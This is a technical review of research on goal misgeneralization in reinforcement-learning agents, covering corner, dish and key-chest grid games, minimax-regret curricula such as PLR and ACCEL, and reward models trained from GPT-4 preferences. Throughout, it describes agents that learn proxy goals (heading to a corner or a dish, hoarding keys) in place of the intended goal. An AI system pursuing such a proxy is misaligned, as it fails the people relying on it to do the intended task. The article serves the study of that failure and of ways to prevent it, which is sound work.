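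Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so an individual comparison, such as the red cross against the red diamond, could partly reflect the random seed. Their averages are more reliable, but the 96 two-goal agents all started as copies of the same 12 networks, so an unusual network would also affect the eight agents copied from it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek covered random seeds much better but tested far fewer shapes.

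The 2022 result therefore applies to one particular set of objects and doesn't establish that agents generally favor color over shape. If Langosco and colleagues had used a green line instead of a red one, they might have found that different agents chose different objects. Their more cautious claim, that the training reward doesn't determine which feature an agent will follow, still holds.

A choice between two objects also shows only which feature has more influence, but the agent may depend on both. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) criticizes such forced choices in tests of image classifiers and proposes suppressing one feature at a time and measuring how much performance drops. In the maze, researchers could keep a single line, swap its color channels, and count the extra steps the agent needs. They could then restore the color, distort the shape, and count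 again.

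## How many counterexamples training needs

When the training reward fits two goals equally well, the network and the random seed determine which one an agent learns. Training on distinguishing levels, where the proxy goal earns clearly less reward, removes some of their influence. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that a 2% share of these levels prevented most goal failures, but they tested no smaller share other than zero. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues varied the share from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They also tested training methods that search for distinguishing levels and repeat them.

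### Three games on a grid

The group rebuilt the corner maze and Keys and Chests as simpler games that run much faster. Each level is a grid of 13 by 13 squares, and each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent receives several grids of zeros and ones instead of a picture, with one grid for the walls, one for the mouse and one for the cheese. This means objects can't vanish when an image shrinks, as the lines did in the 2022 color test. An episode lasts at most 128 steps.

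In Cheese in the Corner, the new corner maze, the cheese is normally at the top left, but in distinguishing levels it is in a random spot. In Keys and Chests, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so a lower score on the distinguishing levels can't be due to less available reward. The 2022 paper gave only ratios, which didn't rule this out.

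The third game, Cheese on a Dish, replaces the maze with the yellow line. The cheese normally lies on a dish. In distinguishing levels the two are apart, and touching either one ends the episode. The cheese and dish would otherwise be interchangeable to the network, so the group deliberately favored the proxy goal. They made the dish easier to learn by marking its position in six grids and the cheese's in only one.

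The group also checked that low scores came from a wrong goal. Agents did well on ordinary levels, and those that missed the cheese on distinguishing levels usually reached the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, the group counted the keys an agent carried, since any beyond three are useless on those levels.

### Regret

The regret of a policy on a level is the return it gives up there compared with the best possible policy:

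$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is a level and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average discounted return of policy $\pi$ on that level, measured by the intended goal. If the cheese is 20 steps away, the best possible return is $0.999^{19}$, or about 0.98. An agent that goes to the corner and stays there gets a return of 0, so its regret is 0.98. If walls cut off the cheese, every policy has a return of 0 and a regret of 0.

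Regret also gives an exact meaning to "clearly less" in the definition of a distinguishing level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing by a margin $C$ if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal has regret above $C$ on the intended goal. One such policy is enough, because another policy that heads perfectly for the corner may happen to pass through the cheese. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the intended one.

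### When a proxy-seeker is good enough

Standard training aims for the highest average return over a fixed mixture of levels. It never reaches the exact maximum, so the theorems consider every policy within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of it. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share at test, with all other levels non-distinguishing and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem on average return states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ with

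$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon
\quad\text{and}\quad
V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{test}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{test}}) - \beta C,$$

where $\Lambda$ stands for a mixture of levels. This policy is also perfect for the proxy goal at test.

Suppose pursuing the proxy lowers the return on 1% of training levels, and training stops once the average return is within 2% of the best, which is 0.90. A pure proxy-seeker earns as much as the best policy on the other 99% of levels. On the 1%, it earns at most 1 point less per level, so its average return is at least 0.89. That is above the cutoff of about 0.88, so training may stop with this policy. If every test level is distinguishing by a margin of 0.5, the policy's average return there is more than 0.5 below the best.

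Raising $\alpha$ just above $\varepsilon$ may not solve the problem, because a policy that loses slightly over 0.5 on each distinguishing level loses only slightly over $0.5\alpha$ on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this average loss is sure to exceed $\varepsilon$ only once $\alpha$ reaches 4%.

The theorem establishes that a bad policy may pass as well as a good one, but it has no term for which of them a network learns more easily. It also gives no way to know $\varepsilon$ before training, and it can't predict the share of counterexamples at which a particular game will go wrong.

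### An adversary that chooses the levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different aim, minimax expected regret. A program called the adversary chooses the mixture of levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and training tries to minimize that regret. In the example above, the adversary would choose only levels where the cheese is away from the corner, raising the proxy-seeker's average regret from about 0.005 to about 0.5, far above the margin of 0.02. It no longer matters how rarely the level generator produces such levels, provided the adversary can find them.

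The theorem on regret states that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret satisfies

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{test}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{test}}) - \varepsilon$$

for every test mixture. The proof is short. The adversary could have chosen the test mixture itself, so the policy's regret there is no greater than its worst-case regret. A policy that sees the whole level can be optimal in each one, so the smallest possible worst case is zero. The policy's worst case is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, and so is its loss at test.

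Each step depends on an assumption. The adversary must be able to use every kind of level that will occur at test, and the reward must be correct on those levels. The adversary must also find the mixture of levels with the most regret. If it only comes within some distance of that mixture, the guarantee weakens by the same amount. Finally, the theorem assumes that training reduces the worst case.

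The policy must also see the whole level. A CoinRun agent sees only its surroundings, so it may have to choose between two routes without knowing which leads to the coin. Even the best policy then has some regret that training can't remove. Suppose this unavoidable regret is 0.3 on the worst levels and zero on the test levels. An agent could then lose up to 0.3 on the test levels without increasing its worst-case regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once an agent has reached the minimax regret bound on every level, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall any further.

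An adversary that chose levels only for their low return would do worse, because it would favor unsolvable levels, where no policy can earn anything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested such an adversary in the corner maze. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary corner levels. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

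### Random sampling, PLR and ACCEL

The group compared three ways of choosing levels. With each one, they trained the policy using PPO for 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests.

Random sampling, also called domain randomization, draws new levels from the fixed mixture for every round of training. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats it as the special case in which the level-selection program gives every level the same score.

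Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels in this study. In some rounds it draws new levels, lets the agent play them, estimates its regret on each and stores the levels with the highest estimates. In other rounds the agent plays levels from the store, and in the version used here the policy learns only from these. PLR can repeat a rare level many times, but only after the generator has produced it.

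After each training round, ACCEL also makes altered copies of the levels just used and keeps those with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, 12 random edits added or removed walls or moved the mouse. In Keys and Chests, they could also move a key or a chest. The edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests, so ACCEL could make many levels with displaced cheese from one such level, but could not make any from a level with the cheese in the corner.

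### Two estimates of regret

Calculating regret requires the best possible return on a level, which is usually unknown. The group's practical estimate uses the highest return that the agent has ever obtained on that level:

$$\hat G(\pi;\theta) = \hat V_{\text{best so far}}(\theta) - \hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta).$$

The second term is the current policy's average return there. The estimate is high if an agent once reached the cheese by chance but now walks past it.

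For comparison, the group also calculated the best return exactly. In the cheese games, this only requires finding the shortest path. In Keys and Chests, the program picks the best of 21,600 orders of collecting three keys and opening three chests. This is possible in a small grid game but not in most tasks, so the comparison indicates how well the methods could do with a better estimate.

### What the agents learned

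With random sampling, goal misgeneralization persisted until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough.

The group reports shares, but its settings allow a rough count of levels. Each round runs 256 games in parallel for 128 steps each. If every game gets a new level in each round, 200 million steps cover about 1.6 million levels.

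| Share of distinguishing levels | Approximate number in training | Cheese in the Corner, random sampling | Cheese on a Dish, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16 | Goes to the corner | Goes to the dish |
| 0.1% | 1,600 | Goes to the corner | Goes to the dish, but improves with longer training |
| 1% | 16,000 | Goes to the corner | Mostly goes to the cheese |
| 10% | 160,000 | Mostly goes to the cheese | Mostly goes to the cheese |

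Thousands of counterexamples did not correct the agent in the corner maze. They were scattered among more than a million levels where going to the corner worked perfectly.

Regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them were robust when 1% of the generator's levels were distinguishing, and some were robust at smaller shares. As the theory predicts, the adversary used distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, except when regret was estimated in Keys and Chests. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every share above zero. At a share of 0.001% in the cheese games, it would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing levels from the generator and got the rest by editing copies of levels.

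These methods take more computing time, about 80 minutes per run in the cheese games compared with 40 for random sampling, because the agent also plays levels just so they can be rated. In Cheese on a Dish, the group extended random sampling from 200 million to 1,500 million steps. At a share of 0.1%, the agent gradually stopped going to the dish, but at lower shares it still did worse than most of the regret-based methods had done after 200 million steps.

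The theorem's guarantee covers every share of distinguishing levels, including zero, but the actual methods fell short of it. At 0%, PLR has no distinguishing levels to store and ACCEL has none to copy. ACCEL prevented the failure even at 0% when its edits could move the cheese anywhere or swap the numbers of keys and chests. With such edits, the designers don't need to know that the cheese's position is the problem, but they do have to include it among the things the program may change.

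Averages can also hide gaps in what an agent has learned. For one agent from each setting in the corner maze, the researchers kept the walls and starting square fixed and tried 122 positions for the cheese. Agents trained with better methods or larger shares of counterexamples generally reached the cheese in more positions, but some still failed at certain positions.

### Why ACCEL failed in Keys and Chests

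ACCEL did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests when it used estimated regret. The estimate uses the best result the agent has achieved, and the agent is unlikely to get a good result by chance on levels with only three chests. The invented numbers below, which ignore discounting, show how this misleads the adversary.

| Level | Best possible | Best so far | Latest average | Actual regret | Estimated regret |
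|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that always wastes time on keys never learns how much it could have earned. Its estimated regret is therefore zero on the levels where its actual regret is highest, and the adversary drops the levels that would have corrected it. ACCEL then fills its store with copies of the wrong levels. PLR used the same estimate and also failed to raise the share of distinguishing levels, but it can't copy the wrong ones. ACCEL worked well in the same game with exact regret, so the estimate probably caused the failure.

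In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also find that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and they propose a new estimate that performs better in their tests. They aimed to improve performance on new levels in general. Another option is to choose levels by "learnability", which favors levels the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This could help where a proxy-seeker occasionally reaches the intended goal by accident. If the agent never reaches the intended goal on a level, that level would score zero and the method would overlook it.

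### Why CoinRun needed only 2%

In the 2022 result, a 2% share of counterexamples cut goal failures in CoinRun to about a third, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe it as preventing goal misgeneralization. The threshold of about 10% in the corner maze still looks much higher, but the two figures come from different tests.

One difference is how the network receives the objects. The group varied the number of grids that marked the dish, and with one grid instead of six, even random sampling worked fairly well at small shares of counterexamples. Even within the same game, whether a given share is enough can therefore depend on how prominent the proxy is in the input. The corner of the maze may be an especially prominent proxy because it is always in the same part of the input.

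The studies also used different PPO learning rates, 0.0005 for Langosco and colleagues and 0.00005 for the 2025 study. Agents in both CoinRun and the corner maze trained for 200 million steps, so the newer agents, with their lower learning rate, may have had less opportunity to change behavior they learned early. The CoinRun agents also trained repeatedly on the same 100,000 levels, whereas the grid games kept generating new levels at random. Neither study isolates the effect of these choices.

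The penalty for pursuing the proxy also varies, and is usually smaller for collecting spare keys than for missing displaced cheese. But the corner maze and Keys and Chests had about the same threshold, so the size of the penalty can't be the only factor. The 2% and 10% figures apply to particular combinations of game, input and training, and a developer can't use them to predict what share of counterexamples another task will need.

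### The proxy as a stage of learning

*Math for AI safety* (2026) lists developing a theory that predicts out-of-distribution behavior as an open problem, and uses a one-dimensional version of CoinRun as its example. Such a theory would have to predict whether training produces "move right" or "go to the coin".

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, approach this question by studying the order in which an agent learns different behaviors. They simplified the corner maze further by removing the inner walls, so that they could calculate regret exactly. In one run, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and in a random spot in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top left but passed through the cheese if it could,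 and only later went straight to the cheese. The agent thus went through a stage of following the corner proxy, even though doing so reduced its reward in most levels.

Their explanation is a tradeoff between regret and complexity. For an idealized learner that has seen $n$ episodes, a policy is more favored the lower its value of

$$nG + \lambda \log n,$$

where $G$ is its average regret and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Early on, a simple policy with high regret can win. The learner switches to the more complex policy at the number of episodes $n^*$ for which

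$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{cheese}} - \lambda_{\text{corner}}}{G_{\text{corner}} - G_{\text{cheese}}}.$$

This suggests how the required training might depend on the share of distinguishing levels. If the corner-seeker loses 0.5 on each of them and nothing elsewhere, and the cheese-seeker loses nothing, the denominator is $0.5\alpha$. With an invented complexity gap of 30, the formula gives these results:

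| Share $\alpha$ | Episodes before the switch | Distinguishing levels among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,100 | 510 |
| 1% | 67,000 | 670 |
| 0.1% | 820,000 | 820 |

The absolute numbers mean little, but making counterexamples ten times rarer lengthens training by a factor of about 12 or 13, so the number of counterexamples the learner needs grows only slowly. This pattern would fit the longer runs in Cheese on a Dish. If random sampling needed more than 200 million steps at a share of 0.1%, it would need well over 2 billion at 0.01%, and the group stopped training at 1.5 billion.

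The calculation is only suggestive. Elliott and colleagues confirmed that regret falls in steps while estimated complexity rises, but they have not shown how closely ordinary training follows the idealized learner. They also trained their agents with a simpler method than PPO.

### Preferences from a language model

Regret-based training requires a correct reward on distinguishing levels. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, considered a case where developers can watch an agent on such levels but can't train it there. They used the original Procgen maze, with the cheese in an upper-right region of size 1 to 10.

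The researchers trained an agent for 50 million steps with the ordinary reward, then gave 300 records of its play to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, the answer included the fact that the cheese and its location always occurred together. One published answer listed eight concerns, with a changed cheese location second and others including moving walls, irregular mazes and false cheeses. The researchers followed up only on the cheese's location, which they already knew to be the problem.

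They then let the agent play 158 mazes with the cheese in random places and formed 1,800 pairs of attempts in mazes of the same size. GPT-4 chose the better attempt in each pair. It chose the second one shown 56% of the time and the first 43%, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. From these preferences they trained a reward model $\mathcal R$, a network that assigns a score to each step. The predicted chance that attempt 1 is better than attempt 2 is

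$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\mathcal R_1}}{e^{\mathcal R_1} + e^{\mathcal R_2}},$$

where $\mathcal R_1$ and $\mathcal R_2$ are the total scores of the two attempts. When the reward model clearly preferred one attempt, it agreed with GPT-4 at least 95% of the time, but it identified only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences. The test pairs could include one attempt from a training maze, which may have made these figures look better.

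For the last 25 million steps, the agent returned to its original levels with the new reward in place of the old one, whereas the Aligned AI agent in CoinRun trained on levels with moved coins. The corrected agent earned more on the test mazes than an agent that kept the ordinary reward for all 75 million steps at region sizes 2 to 7 and 9, with the greatest improvement at size 4. At sizes 1, 8 and 10 the two did about equally well, and both kept the maximum reward on training levels.

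The new reward brought no improvement at size 1 because the cheese is always in the corner, so even a perfect reward model would give a corner-seeking agent full reward on every training level. With larger regions, the researchers think the new reward penalized agents for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. But the ordinary reward already gives nothing for that, so the benefit may have come from more frequent feedback during an episode. A comparison with a handmade reward for each step toward the cheese could have tested this.

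The researchers describe one agent for each kind of reward and report no repeats with other random seeds. The seed affected the results of the color and shape experiments a lot, so a difference at a single region size is weak evidence, but an improvement at seven of ten sizes is harder to attribute to chance.

GPT-4 was better at judging maze attempts than at solving mazes. It solved 5 of 50 mazes, each requiring three moves or fewer. Shown 100 attempts, half of them successful, it correctly judged whether the agent had reached the cheese in 77%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as promising for supervising agents on tasks that the supervisor can't do, although a few lines of code could make the same judgments without error.
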